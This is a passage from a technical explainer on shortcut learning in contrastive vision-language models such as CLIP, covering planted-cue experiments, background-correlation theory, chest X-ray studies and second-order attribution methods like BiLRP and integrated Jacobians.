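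A model that recognised every scene perfectly could reach the same loss as one that relied on the number, so the calculation doesn't show which solution training will find. That depends on which is easier to learn, and only an experiment can determine that.

### What happened to CLIP and VSE++

Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, ran this experiment on Flickr30k and MS-COCO, two collections of photographs with five captions per photograph. They assigned each photograph a unique number, pasted that number in handwritten digits across the top of the image, and added the same digits to the end of all five captions. They then fine-tuned the pretrained CLIP on these pairs and trained VSE++, an older and much smaller image-caption model, from scratch.

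The researchers tested retrieval, which means finding the right caption for an image and the right image for a caption. For each direction, they recorded how often a correct match ranked first, in the top five and in the top ten. They added up the six percentages, so a perfect score is 600.

When the test images and captions also had numbers, both models scored perfectly. Without the numbers, VSE++ scored about as well as random guessing because it had learned nothing useful except how to read digits. CLIP kept some of its ability but scored lower than before fine-tuning, so the new training had suppressed features that CLIP already had.

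Two controls make this result convincing. CLIP's scores did not fall when the researchers put numbers only on the images or only in the captions, though VSE++ lost a little when the numbers were in the captions. CLIP's scores also stayed the same when every pair had the same number, which gives no help with matching. The numbers therefore harmed CLIP only when they helped it match images to captions.

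The team also varied how useful the numbers were for matching by drawing them from smaller sets. With 256 possible numbers, about four pairs in a batch of 1,024 share each number. A model that reads only the number then has a loss of log 4, or 1.39. To lower it further, the model must use the scene to tell the four pairs apart. As the set of numbers grew, scores without the numbers fell further, as the loss formula suggests.

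Bleeker and colleagues then tried two known remedies. Latent target decoding adds a second task, in which the model must use the caption's embedding to reconstruct the vector that a separate language model, Sentence-BERT, gives the caption. The model does worse on this task if it discards the caption's content. Implicit feature modification weakens whatever features currently separate the matching pairs from the others, which forces the model to find more. The table shows retrieval scores on test data without the planted numbers. The percentages show how much of the lost score each remedy recovered.

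| Model and dataset | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers | Plus latent target decoding | Plus implicit feature modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 | 463.6 (26%) | 495.2 (55%) |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 | 223.4 (25%) | 235.5 (26%) |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 | 274.6 (67%) | 3.2 (0%) |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 | 71.3 (19%) | 0.7 (0%) |

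(Each remedy had its own comparison runs, whose scores differed by up to 10 points. The table shows those for latent target decoding, but each percentage uses the remedy's own runs.)

Neither remedy came close to undoing the damage in every case. Implicit feature modification helped CLIP but not VSE++, perhaps because CLIP had other features it could use. Some gains are also uncertain. The 27-point gain from latent target decoding for CLIP on Flickr30k is only a little over twice the standard deviation across three training runs.

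A theorem in the same paper goes further. Suppose a photo has two captions, "a couple of boats and a red car" and "a couple of boats and car on a street". According to the theorem, contrastive training never produces an image embedding that contains everything both captions mention, because matching the image to one caption suppresses what only the other contains. The theorem assumes that training keeps only the minimum information needed to match the current caption. However, the loss has no term that penalises extra information, as Bleeker and colleagues acknowledge, and training uses all five captions in turn. They also say it remains unclear how much caption-specific information the models keep. Given these limits, the experiment is much stronger evidence than the theorem.

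### A cue that is only usually right

Natural cues are rarely as informative as a unique number. Suppose a batch of 1,024 photographs has 14 kinds of background in equal numbers, and a model matches images with captions by background alone. About 73 pairs share each background, so the loss is log 73, or 4.29. This is well below 6.93, but most of the loss remains, and the model still has to learn about the animals to reduce it further. The remaining loss does not explain why the model would keep using the background as well.

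The CounterAnimal paper by Wang and colleagues has a theoretical answer. In their model of the data, every image-caption pair has a label $y$, which is 1 or −1 (say, polar bear or brown bear), and a background $a$, which is also 1 or −1 (snow or grass). Two numbers describe the pair:

$$z_{inv}\sim\mathcal{N}(y,\ \sigma_{inv}^2),\qquad z_{spu}\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu_{spu}\,a,\ \sigma_{spu}^2),\qquad \Pr(a=y)=p_{spu}$$

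The invariant feature $z_{inv}$ is a noisy measurement of the animal, and the spurious feature $z_{spu}$ is a noisy measurement of the background. The background has strength $\mu_{spu}$, compared with 1 for the animal. In training, the background usually matches the animal, so $p_{spu}$ is close to 1.

Both encoders are linear, with weight matrices $W_I$ and $W_T$, and the loss is a simplified version of CLIP's. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$, then

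$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{2n(n-1)}\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\left[(s_{ij}-s_{ii})+(s_{ji}-s_{ii})\right]+\frac{\rho}{2}\left\lVert W_I^{\top}W_T\right\rVert_F^2$$

The sum rewards matching pairs for being more similar than mismatched ones, and the last term stops the weights from growing without limit. Given enough data, the combined weights that minimise this loss approach a simple table, here written in terms of the two features:

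$$\frac{1}{\rho}\begin{pmatrix}1+\sigma_{inv}^2 & 2\mu_{spu}p_{spu}-1\\ 2\mu_{spu}p_{spu}-1 & 1+\sigma_{spu}^2\end{pmatrix}$$

The top-left entry links the animal in the image to the animal in the caption. The entry below it links the background in the image to the animal in the caption. This second entry is positive because snow and polar bears occur together in the training data. Snow therefore raises the similarity with the caption "polar bear" whether or not the image contains one.

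The theorem gives the cost when the background contradicts the animal. It assumes that the background correlation is nearly perfect, that the background is less noisy than the animal, that the encoders have at least as many input dimensions as there are training examples (up to a constant factor), and that the background is strong enough: $\mu_{spu}\ge(\sigma_{inv}^2+2)/2$. With high probability, the zero-shot error on images with the wrong background is then at least $1-\Phi(\kappa_1)$, apart from a term that vanishes as the data grows, where

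$$\kappa_1=\frac{A-B}{\sqrt{A^2\sigma_{inv}^2+B^2\sigma_{spu}^2}}$$

Here $A=1+\sigma_{inv}^2$ and $B=2\mu_{spu}p_{spu}-1$ are the two table entries just described, without the factor $1/\rho$. $\Phi(\kappa_1)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $\kappa_1$. Under the assumptions, $\kappa_1$ falls to zero or below as $p_{spu}$ approaches 1, so the model gets at least about half of these images wrong.

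For example, let $\sigma_{inv}=1$, $\sigma_{spu}=0.5$ and $p_{spu}=0.95$. If the background is twice as strong as the animal, the formula gives an error of 63% when the two conflict, compared with under 3% when they agree. If they are equally strong, which violates the theorem's assumption, the figures are 30% and 8%. So a moderate background still misleads the model, but the severe failure depends on a dominant one. (The published derivation treats the background's strength as 1 at some steps. Using $\mu_{spu}$ throughout raises the 63% to about 77%, so the conclusion stands.)

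This mechanism differs from the one in the number example. The simplified loss has no logarithm or softmax, so its training pressure never fades. The model uses the background simply because its weights copy the correlations in the data.

The theorem also doesn't compute the error of models trained in other ways, such as supervised classifiers, which can pick up the same correlation. The claim that CLIP's objective offers no *additional* robustness therefore rests on an experiment. Wang and colleagues built ColoredCOCO, a dataset with nine object classes and coloured backgrounds. In training, 80% of the images in each class had that class's own colour, and the test images had different colours. Fine-tuning CLIP with its own contrastive loss gave no meaningful gain in robustness over fine-tuning the image encoder as an ordinary classifier. Captions that named the background colour as well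 as the object didn't help either. Every model started from a pretrained CLIP encoder, so the result applies to fine-tuning, and pretraining from scratch could turn out differently.

### Symbols on chest X-rays

Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, found a clear difference between the two kinds of training when they trained models on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. They gave each of five findings, such as an enlarged heart, its own symbol. They marked 81% of the training images with the symbols for all the findings the patient had, and 9% with the symbols for all the findings the patient did not have. They left the other 10% unmarked.

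One model was a ResNet-50 trained with ordinary supervision to predict the five findings. The other used the same kind of network as the image encoder in CLIP-style training on X-rays and reports. Palepu and Beam expected the CLIP-style model to rely less on the symbols because the reports never mention them.

They tested both models on 234 X-rays from CheXpert in three versions: without symbols, with each finding's symbol on every X-ray that showed the finding, and with each finding's symbol only on X-rays that did not show it. They then fine-tuned the models on 1% of CheXpert's training images, without symbols, and tested them again. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the five findings.

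| Model trained with symbols | No symbols | Symbol on positives | Symbol on negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| CLIP-style, zero-shot | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| Supervised, then fine-tuned | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| CLIP-style, then fine-tuned | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

The supervised model followed the symbols almost perfectly, even when they were wrong. The CLIP-style model relied on them less, but its AUROC of 0.165 was still far below the 0.5 of random guessing. A cue can be useful even if the text doesn't mention it. Here, the symbols predicted the findings that the reports describe.

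After fine-tuning, the difference looks much larger (0.648 against 0.012), but the comparison was not quite fair because the supervised model kept the output layer trained on the symbols, while the CLIP-style encoder got a new one trained only on clean X-rays. Some of the encoder's advantage may come from this new layer.

Palepu and Beam also used integrated gradients to make attribution maps of the models before fine-tuning. The CLIP-style model's maps looked much the same whether or not it had trained with symbols, which they took as a sign that the two versions worked in similar ways. But with symbols on the negative X-rays, the version trained on clean images had an AUROC of 0.737 and the version trained with symbols had one of 0.165, so similar maps evidently don't guarantee similar behaviour.

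### From planted cues to natural ones

Planted cues show what a training method will do when an easy shortcut exists, but not how often natural data contains one or how strong it is. Palepu and Beam say their symbols were probably more closely tied to the diagnosis than cues in a typical dataset, and Bleeker and colleagues' numbers identified each photograph perfectly. The numbers also had nothing to do with the scene, whereas a natural background is part of it, captions may mention it, and it is sometimes legitimate evidence about which animal is likely to be present.

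Planted-cue experiments also differ from pretraining in scale. They fine-tune a model on a small collection in which every pair has the same kind of cue, while pretraining uses 400 million varied pairs, and any one cue helps with only some of them. A model that ignores scenes during this fine-tuning may learn a great deal about them in pretraining. For these reasons, the size of the effect in a planted experiment doesn't carry over to natural shortcuts.

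#### The opening sentence of a long caption

One natural shortcut, found in the text, is nearly as informative to the model as the printed number. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of CLIP fine-tuned on captions of several sentences. Such captions, whether written by people or language models, usually open with a sentence that summarises the image. This sentence is often enough to identify the image, so the model can lower its loss without learning to use the rest of the caption.

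They tested Long-CLIP, a well-known model of this kind, on DOCCI, a set of photographs with detailed descriptions. The model had to find the photograph that matched a given description. Swapping the first and fourth sentences lowered its accuracy by 9.7 percentage points, and deleting the first sentence, which summarizes the photograph, lowered it by 17.1. The swap is the better test because deleting the summary also removes information. On average, images were slightly more similar to the summary alone (0.320) than to the whole description (0.308).

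Part of this bias predates the fine-tuning. When Lavoie and colleagues put copies of the uninformative sentence "This is a photo." in front of short descriptions, retrieval got worse for the original CLIP and three related models, all of which had trained mostly on single-sentence captions. Long-CLIP's training then added to the bias, since it also matches each image to the summary sentence alone.

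Their remedy keeps the contrastive loss and changes the training text. It still trains on the full captions, but replaces the separate summary with a random selection of the other sentences, and sometimes uses padding to move these further back. On DOCCI, Long-CLIP's accuracy was 75.2% after three rounds of training. Leaving the summary out of the separate caption raised it to 80.9%. The complete method reached 79.7% but did better on short captions. It also reduced the accuracy drop from swapping sentences from 9.7 points to 3.5. For two of the related models, SigLIP and SigLIP2, the swap still lowered accuracy by more than 6 points.

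### Data or objective

Researchers disagree about where shortcuts come from. Kauffmann and colleagues found Clever Hans effects in several pretrained encoders and attribute them more to the biases of the learning method than to the data. Researchers studying CLIP's robustness have attributed most of what CLIP does well to the data, which suggests that the data also causes its failures.

The main evidence for the role of training data comes from Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They asked why CLIP's accuracy holds up so well on variants of ImageNet, such as sketches or objects photographed against random backgrounds. They measured effective robustness, using ImageNet-trained models as the baseline.

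To separate the effect of language from that of the images, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained a CLIP model on these images with the text, and an ordinary classifier on the same images with class labels. The two models were about equally robust, and both were much less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. So training on captions did not by itself produce the robustness of OpenAI's model.

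Fang and colleagues then removed most of the language from training. They pretrained an encoder on about 15 million Flickr images without text, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet, against 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions, and had similar effective robustness. Training on ImageNet images with image-only contrastive methods gave little or no effective robustness, and changing the prompts made no real difference. They concluded that the variety of the training images explains nearly all of CLIP's advantage.

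These experiments measure accuracy on new kinds of images, not reliance on a particular cue, so a model can do well on sketches and still rely on snow to recognize polar bears. CounterAnimal exposed this kind of weakness in CLIP, but its results also support part of the case for data, because models trained on better-filtered data had smaller accuracy drops.

The experiments with planted cues show that the objective matters too. Bleeker and colleagues kept the data the same and added a reconstruction task, and VSE++ on Flickr30k rose from chance performance to recover two thirds of its lost score. Lavoie and colleagues kept the loss the same and weakened the shortcut by changing which sentences the model was given. The two explanations are therefore compatible. The data determines which cues go with the right answer, and the objective affects how heavily a model relies on the cues it finds.

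It's harder to say which contributes more, although Kauffmann and colleagues do. A fair comparison would train models with different objectives on the same images and measure how much each relies on the same cues. The X-ray experiment comes closest, and there contrastive training led to less reliance on the planted cue than supervised training did. This is evidence against the contrastive objective being especially prone to shortcuts, but the experiment used only one kind of planted symbol and 234 test images, so it can't settle the question for models trained on web data.

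## Tracing a similarity score to image regions

The experiments with planted cues tested models on shortcuts that the researchers had chosen. To find the shortcuts a pretrained model learned on its own, researchers need to see which parts of an image its output depends on. With an ordinary classifier, they would start with a heat map. But a contrastive model compares two inputs, and a heat map of one input leaves out the other.

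### Why a heat map of one input falls short

Write $\Phi(x)$ for the embedding of image $x$ and $\Phi_k(x)$ for its $k$-th number. The similarity of two images is a sum of products:

$$y=\sum_k \Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x')$$

A large value in one embedding adds nothing to this sum if the matching value in the other embedding is zero. How much a logo in one photograph affects the score therefore depends on what the other photograph contains.

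Ordinary attribution methods are first-order, meaning that they give each feature its own share of the score. Researchers can apply them to a similarity score by holding one input fixed and dividing the score among the regions of the other. Suppose they do this in both directions for two photographs of garbage trucks, and both heat maps highlight a logo and a truck. The maps don't show whether the model matched logo with logo and truck with truck, or matched the words on one logo with the truck in the other photograph, which is possible in a model trained on captions.

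Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, point out that every term in a similarity score involves both inputs. They therefore divide the score among pairs of features, one from each input, a method called second-order attribution. An ordinary heat map is less of a problem in zero-shot classification, where the text is a short prompt with little besides the class name.

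### From relevance propagation to pairs of regions

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method that exposed the copyright tag on horse pictures, works backwards from a network's output one layer at a time. Let $z_{jk}$ be the amount that neuron $j$ contributed to neuron $k$ in the next layer. In the simplest version, this is the activation of $j$ multiplied by the weight of the connection. If $R_k$ is the part of the score that has reached neuron $k$, then neuron $j$ receives

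$$R_j=\sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}}\,R_k$$

If a neuron holds 0.8 of the score and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) assigns them 0.6 and 0.2. It redistributes each neuron's full share, so the total stays the same all the way to the pixels. This proportional split is the simplest rule, but it becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 5 and −4, a score of 1 would split into 5 and −4. Practical versions of LRP modify the rule to avoid this.

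BiLRP extends the method to similarity scores by passing back the relevance of pairs of neurons, one from each image:

$$R_{jj'}=\sum_{k,k'}\frac{z_{jk}\,z_{j'k'}}{\sum_{j,j'}z_{jk}\,z_{j'k'}}\,R_{kk'}$$

Tracking every pair through every layer would be slow. Kauffmann and colleagues describe an equivalent shortcut calculation:

$$\mathrm{BiLRP}(y)=\sum_k \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x))\otimes \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x'))$$

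The program first runs ordinary LRP for each embedding dimension, once per image, to find each region's share of that dimension's value. It then multiplies each region's share in one image by each region's share in the other (the $\otimes$ operation). Finally, it adds the products over all the dimensions.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose an embedding has two dimensions, and each of two photographs, A and B, has two regions, a logo and a truck. LRP gives these shares:

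| | Logo | Truck | Embedding value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A, dimension 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Photograph A, dimension 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Photograph B, dimension 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Photograph B, dimension 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The similarity is 4 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 14, which is the sum of the contributions from four pairs of regions. The two logos contribute 3 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 6, and the two trucks contribute 1 × 0 + 2 × 2 = 4. The truck in A and the logo in B contribute 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, and the logo in A and the truck in B contribute 3 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0.

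Only 4 of the 14 points come from matching the truck in A with the truck in B. An ordinary heat map of A would give 8 points to the truck and 6 to the logo, as if the model had mainly recognised the truck, because the truck's total would include 4 points from its match with the logo in B.

Two images of 224 by 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion pixel pairs. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore grouped pixels into patches and drew lines only between patches that contributed noticeably to the similarity.

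### Text on X-rays, logos on trucks

Kauffmann and colleagues applied BiLRP to PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology images and their captions, in the preprint of a study later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (2025). They simulated the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when X-rays of infected patients were scarce, by merging X-rays from two collections. The 2,597 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) were taken between 1992 and 2015 and were all negative for COVID-19. Another 342 positive and 193 negative X-rays came from a public GitHub collection compiled from many sources.

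The team trained a classifier on PubMedCLIP's embeddings and tested it on new patients. Its class-balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and on negative images, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly, but its class-balanced accuracy on the GitHub images was only 75.2%. It labeled 10 of the 25 negative GitHub images as positive, a false positive rate of 40%, but with so few images the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 23% to 59%.

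Even the overall figure is less impressive than it looks. The test set had 70 positive images from GitHub, 25 negative images from GitHub and 45 negative images from the NIH. A rule that labeled every GitHub image "COVID-19" and every NIH image "no COVID-19" would score 82.1%. The same rule would score 50% on the GitHub images alone, so the classifier did use more than the source of the image.

To check whether the encoder was responsible, Kauffmann and colleagues ran BiLRP on pairs of COVID-positive X-rays. In the two pairs they show, the similarity came from text-like annotations on both images. This analysis didn't require knowing which collection an image came from or choosing a diagnostic task first. They argue that the reliance on text explains the false positives, because it makes positive and negative GitHub images hard to tell apart.

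The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Two example pairs can't show how often annotations dominate the similarity. BiLRP also decomposes a similarity score that weights every embedding dimension equally, whereas a trained classifier learns its own weights and can give less weight to the dimensions that respond to text. The GitHub images differ from the NIH images in more than their annotations, so the false positive rate doesn't isolate the effect of text.

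In their experiments on everyday photographs, Kauffmann and colleagues compared the original CLIP with SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two encoders that learn from images without captions. Both are trained to give similar embeddings to altered copies of the same picture, made for example by cropping it and changing its colours. The comparison also included an ordinary supervised network, and all four models used the ResNet-50 architecture. The team trained linear classifiers to distinguish ImageNet's eight kinds of truck and, separately, sixteen kinds of fish.

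For two photographs of garbage trucks, BiLRP traced CLIP's similarity score to a logo with text in the lower left corner of each, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched the trucks themselves. For photographs of fish that also showed people, all three encoders matched the people and barely responded to the fish. CLIP focused on faces in particular.

The researchers then changed the test data so that these cues no longer helped. They added a logo to every truck image. For the fish, they kept only images with people and rebalanced the classes. The table shows class-balanced accuracy in percent.

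| Model | Trucks | Trucks, logo on every image | Fish | Fish, only images with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The truck result is good evidence of a shortcut. Adding a logo lowered CLIP's accuracy by 4.5 points and the other models' by at most 0.6, so CLIP's drop probably wasn't just due to the logo covering part of the picture. CLIP went from the best of the four on trucks to almost 3 points behind the supervised network. Its accuracy recovered when the team removed the internal features that responded most to text. CLIP still classified four out of five trucks correctly with a logo on every image, so it had other cues to use.

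For fish, the BiLRP maps suggest a more serious problem with CLIP than the accuracy figures do. CLIP lost 2.7 points on the images with people, but the supervised network lost 2.0, which suggests that those images are somewhat harder in general. Barlow Twins lost 7.5 points. All three encoders had shown the same preference for people, so the maps did not predict how much accuracy each would lose. One possible reason is that CLIP's embedding still contains enough information about the fish for a linear classifier to use, even if that information adds little to the similarity of two images.

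Kauffmann and colleagues trace the focus on people in SimCLR and Barlow Twins to cropping. A person in the middle of a photograph tends to appear in both cropped copies and is enough to match them. In CLIP, text and faces often help to identify the right caption. These explanations make sense, but CLIP also learned from different images, which may account for part of the difference in what the models focus on.

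#### Shortcuts without a location

Some shortcuts are spread over the whole image. Kauffmann and colleagues found one in D2Neighbors, a simple model for industrial inspection that flags a product as defective if its picture differs too much, pixel by pixel, from pictures of intact products. In LRP heat maps, most of the score fell on the real defects, but some was scattered over the background.

To explain the scattered part of the score, the team added a step that converts the image into patterns of different frequencies and back. This leaves the prediction unchanged but lets LRP divide the score among frequencies as well as pixels. Most of the unexplained score came from high frequencies, or very fine detail. When the team switched to a resizing method that smooths out such detail, the share of defects the model missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though image quality had improved.

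D2Neighbors is not contrastive, but a contrastive model could similarly rely on camera noise or traces of image compression. A map of regions would show such a cue only as a faint haze that is easy to dismiss.

### Which words match which regions

Kauffmann and colleagues compared images with images, while CLIP's training and zero-shot predictions compare images with text. Moeller and colleagues developed a second-order attribution for image-text similarity. Let $g$ be the image encoder, $h$ the text encoder and $f(a,b)=g(a)\cdot h(b)$ the similarity of image $a$ and caption $b$. The method also needs two uninformative reference inputs: a black image, $r_a$, and a caption made only of padding, $r_b$.

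The program moves from the black image to the real one in small steps. At each step it computes the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each embedding value responds to a small change in each image feature. The average of these tables is the integrated Jacobian:

$$J^a_{ki}\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial g_k(x_n)}{\partial x_i},\qquad x_n=r_a+\frac{n}{N}(a-r_a)$$

It does the same for the caption. The attribution to image feature $i$ and text feature $j$ is then

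$$A_{ij}=\sum_k\big[(a-r_a)_i\,J^a_{ki}\big]\big[(b-r_b)_j\,J^b_{kj}\big]$$

The formula has the same form as BiLRP. The first bracket attributes one embedding value to the image features, and the second attributes it to the text features. The formula multiplies the two attributions and sums the products over the embedding dimensions. It can be separated into two brackets only because neither encoder receives the other's input.

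Apart from a small numerical error, the attributions add up to

$$f(a,b)-f(r_a,b)-f(a,r_b)+f(r_a,r_b)$$

This equals the similarity only if the last three terms are close to zero. If the real pair has a similarity of 0.30 and each of the three comparisons with a reference has a similarity of 0.10, the attributions add up to 0.20, and a third of the score is missing from the map.

Moeller and colleagues usually stop at the second-last hidden layer because continuing to the pixels would take a great deal of computation. They add up the results to get one number for each pair of image patch and text token. Users can then pick a word to see its heat map, or pick a region to see which words match it. A drawback of stopping early is that attention has already mixed information between patches, so a patch of grass next to a cow may contain information about the cow.

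To test which image regions CLIP matches with which words, the team used captioned photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. With integrated Jacobians, the patch that OpenAI's ViT-B/16 matched most strongly with an object's name was inside that object's box in 79.0% of cases from MS-COCO. Interaction-CAM, a simpler gradient-based method, reached 54.6% on the same model. An identical architecture trained on LAION data reached 63.3% with integrated Jacobians. This rose to 83.2% after the team fine-tuned the LAION model on MS-COCO with the usual contrastive loss, although the training included no information about where the objects were.

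Results varied widely between objects. In the LAION model before fine-tuning, on average 92% of the positive attribution for "sheep" was inside the box, but only 7% for "snowboard". Object size may explain part of this difference, since even a random map would place little of its weight inside a small box.

Moeller and colleagues also looked at photographs containing two different objects named in the caption. The attribution between an object's name and its own box was positive in 97.1% of cases, and the attribution to the other object's box was negative in 65.6%. They conclude that CLIP often lowers the similarity when a word and a region don't match.

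Moeller and colleagues then examined the cases in which less than a fifth of the attribution was inside the correct box, about 200 for each of three models. In roughly half, the object was in a scene such as a bathroom, an office or a baseball field, where certain things usually appear together. There, CLIP sometimes matched the name of one object with another object nearby. They suggest that contrastive training may not push a model enough to distinguish such objects. A shortcut can form under these conditions, but the maps alone don't show that it caused wrong predictions.

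To check the attributions, the team replaced one object in a caption with a different but plausible one. On a small set of MS-COCO images that they annotated by hand, the similarity fell in 95.2% of cases, and so did the attribution between the replaced word and the original object's box. With captions generated from a template, the figures were 89.1% and 74.1%. A caption with one wrong word still looks like a normal caption, so the model's response to it is easier to interpret than its response to an image with regions removed.

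#### Eating and the cake

A word's attribution can also fall on something the word doesn't name. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) applies integrated Jacobians to 18 pictures from a well-known psychology experiment. One picture shows a boy, a cake and several toys. People who hear "the boy will eat" tend to look at the cake before anyone mentions it. If they hear "the boy will move", they also look at the toys.

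CLIP's attributions followed a similar pattern. Before the sentence named the object, the attribution favoured the right object more strongly after a specific verb such as "eat" than after a general one such as "move". The effect was statistically significant in all four CLIP models tested (p ≤ 0.011). The researchers think it may come from correlations in the training data. The association between cakes and eating is useful here, but CLIP could learn to associate snow with polar bears in the same way. A highlighted region is therefore something the model associates with the word, but the word may not refer to it.

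Shankar and colleagues set all negative attributions to zero because they consider them unreliable, whereas Moeller and colleagues interpret them as penalties for mismatches. The test with replaced words gives some support to Moeller and colleagues' interpretation, since attribution usually fell when the word no longer fitted. But the test measured a change in attribution, which is weaker evidence about whether a single negative value on a map is meaningful.

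### Blocking one group of patches at a time

Another way to find which regions matter is to hide them from the model and see what changes. *Concept Regions Matter* (CVPR 2026) does this with Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), a method that needs no extra training.

CCI sorts the patches into seven clusters with similar vectors, such as the bird, the water and the sky. It then runs the model with one cluster blocked, by setting the attention scores for those patches to minus infinity so that they receive no weight. If the similarity with the class name is normally $s$ and falls to $s_k$ when cluster $k$ is blocked, the cluster's importance is

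$$w_k=\frac{s-s_k}{\sum_j (s-s_j)}$$

Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.30 with "gull", and this falls to 0.22 without the bird, 0.25 without the water and 0.29 without the sky. The drops are 0.08, 0.05 and 0.01. Each region's importance is its share of the total drop, which is 57% for the bird, 36% for the water and 7% for the sky.

Blocking attention avoids painting over part of the picture, which can itself distort the model's output, but it has other weaknesses. If the bird and the water would each be enough for a high similarity, blocking either one changes little, and both look unimportant. The division in the formula also hides the size of the effect, because drops of 0.008, 0.005 and 0.001 would produce the same map as proportionally larger ones.

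The preprint of *Concept Regions Matter* describes blocking the cluster in every layer, but the conference supplement describes blocking it only in the final layer. Blocking it only there could understate the cluster's importance, because other patches may already contain information about it by that point.

#### Deletion and insertion tests

A heat map is faithful if it matches what happens when the highlighted parts are removed. In a deletion test, researchers rank the pixels by importance, replace them with noise starting with the most important, and record the model's accuracy throughout. If the map is faithful, accuracy should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the accuracy curve. An insertion test starts with a blank image and reveals the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better.

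The CCI evaluation changed about 0.5% of the pixels at each of 100 steps, until half the image was altered. The area is roughly the model's average accuracy over those steps. The strongest competing method overall was Grad-ECLIP, which builds heat maps for CLIP from gradients. The table compares CCI with Grad-ECLIP. The first four rows are from the preprint, and the last two are from the supplement, which applies CCI to MedCLIP on chest X-rays.

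| Test | Grad-ECLIP | CCI |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, deletion (lower is better) | 0.246 | 0.181 |
| ImageNet, insertion (higher is better) | 0.384 | 0.418 |
| MS-COCO image retrieval in the top five, deletion | 0.267 | 0.106 |
| MS-COCO image retrieval in the top five, insertion | 0.320 | 0.351 |
| Chest X-rays, deletion | 0.316 | 0.236 |
| Chest X-rays, insertion | 0.322 | 0.380 |

CCI did better on every test, although on photographs its advantage was much larger for deletion than for insertion. The deletion test may particularly suit CCI because CCI's maps consist of solid regions. Covering a solid region hides an object completely, while covering scattered pixels can leave it recognisable. CCI also builds its maps by removing regions, which is close to what the test measures.

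These tests can also produce images unlike any in the training data, such as an image half covered in noise, so a fall in accuracy may partly reflect the unfamiliar input. Comparing a method with random deletion helps because random deletion also damages the image. Moeller and colleagues made this comparison by deleting patches while keeping the caption fixed and measuring the area under the similarity curve. For OpenAI's CLIP, the area was 20.5 with random deletion and 16.3 with integrated Jacobians. Interaction-CAM gave 21.0, slightly worse than random deletion.

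The CCI paper's user study also asked 41 people which heat map best highlighted the features that distinguish a class, and they chose CCI's in 91.2% of comparisons. This shows that people find the maps convincing, but not that the maps are faithful to the model. The participants could judge only where the important features ought to be, and a model that uses a shortcut relies on other parts of the image.

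### A second look at CounterAnimal

*Concept Regions Matter* uses CCI to challenge the usual interpretation of CounterAnimal, the set of animal photographs with easy and hard backgrounds. CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. If backgrounds caused this gap, the extra errors on the hard photographs should come mainly from the background.

For each error, the researchers made a CCI map for the class CLIP wrongly chose. They used GroundedSAM, a segmentation model, to separate the photograph's foreground from its background, and sorted the errors by which part the map overlapped. They then asked the language model GPT-4o whether the right and wrong classes looked alike.

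They attributed 6.23% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.26% of those on hard photographs to the background. Confusions between similar-looking animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah, made up 60.4% of all errors on CounterAnimal. These percentages appear to be shares of the errors, not of all photographs, since 60.4% is higher than the error rate. If so, background errors occurred on about 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones, which would explain 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap between the two sets.

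Conversely, the analysis found that CLIP correctly recognised one water ouzel, a bird that lives along streams, by attending to the water around it. Such a photograph doesn't count as a failure in an accuracy gap, even though the model used a shortcut.

The low share of background errors deserves more caution than it gets in the paper, because the sorting procedure can miss such errors in several ways. For example, a map for the chosen class shows what made the photograph similar to that class, but not why that class scored higher than the correct one. In the earlier husky example, snow raised the similarity with "wolf" from 0.25 to 0.31, just above the 0.30 for "dog". A map for "wolf" would assign about 80% of the similarity to the animal and 20% to the snow, so the procedure would record a foreground error between two similar animals, even though CLIP would have answered "dog" without the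 snow.

The definition of foreground is also broad. The researchers prompted GroundedSAM for the animal and any other "foreground objects", so that a distracting object such as a bucket would count as foreground. This is reasonable for studying backgrounds, but if a model relies on another object, such as the person holding a fish, the procedure doesn't count that shortcut as a background error.

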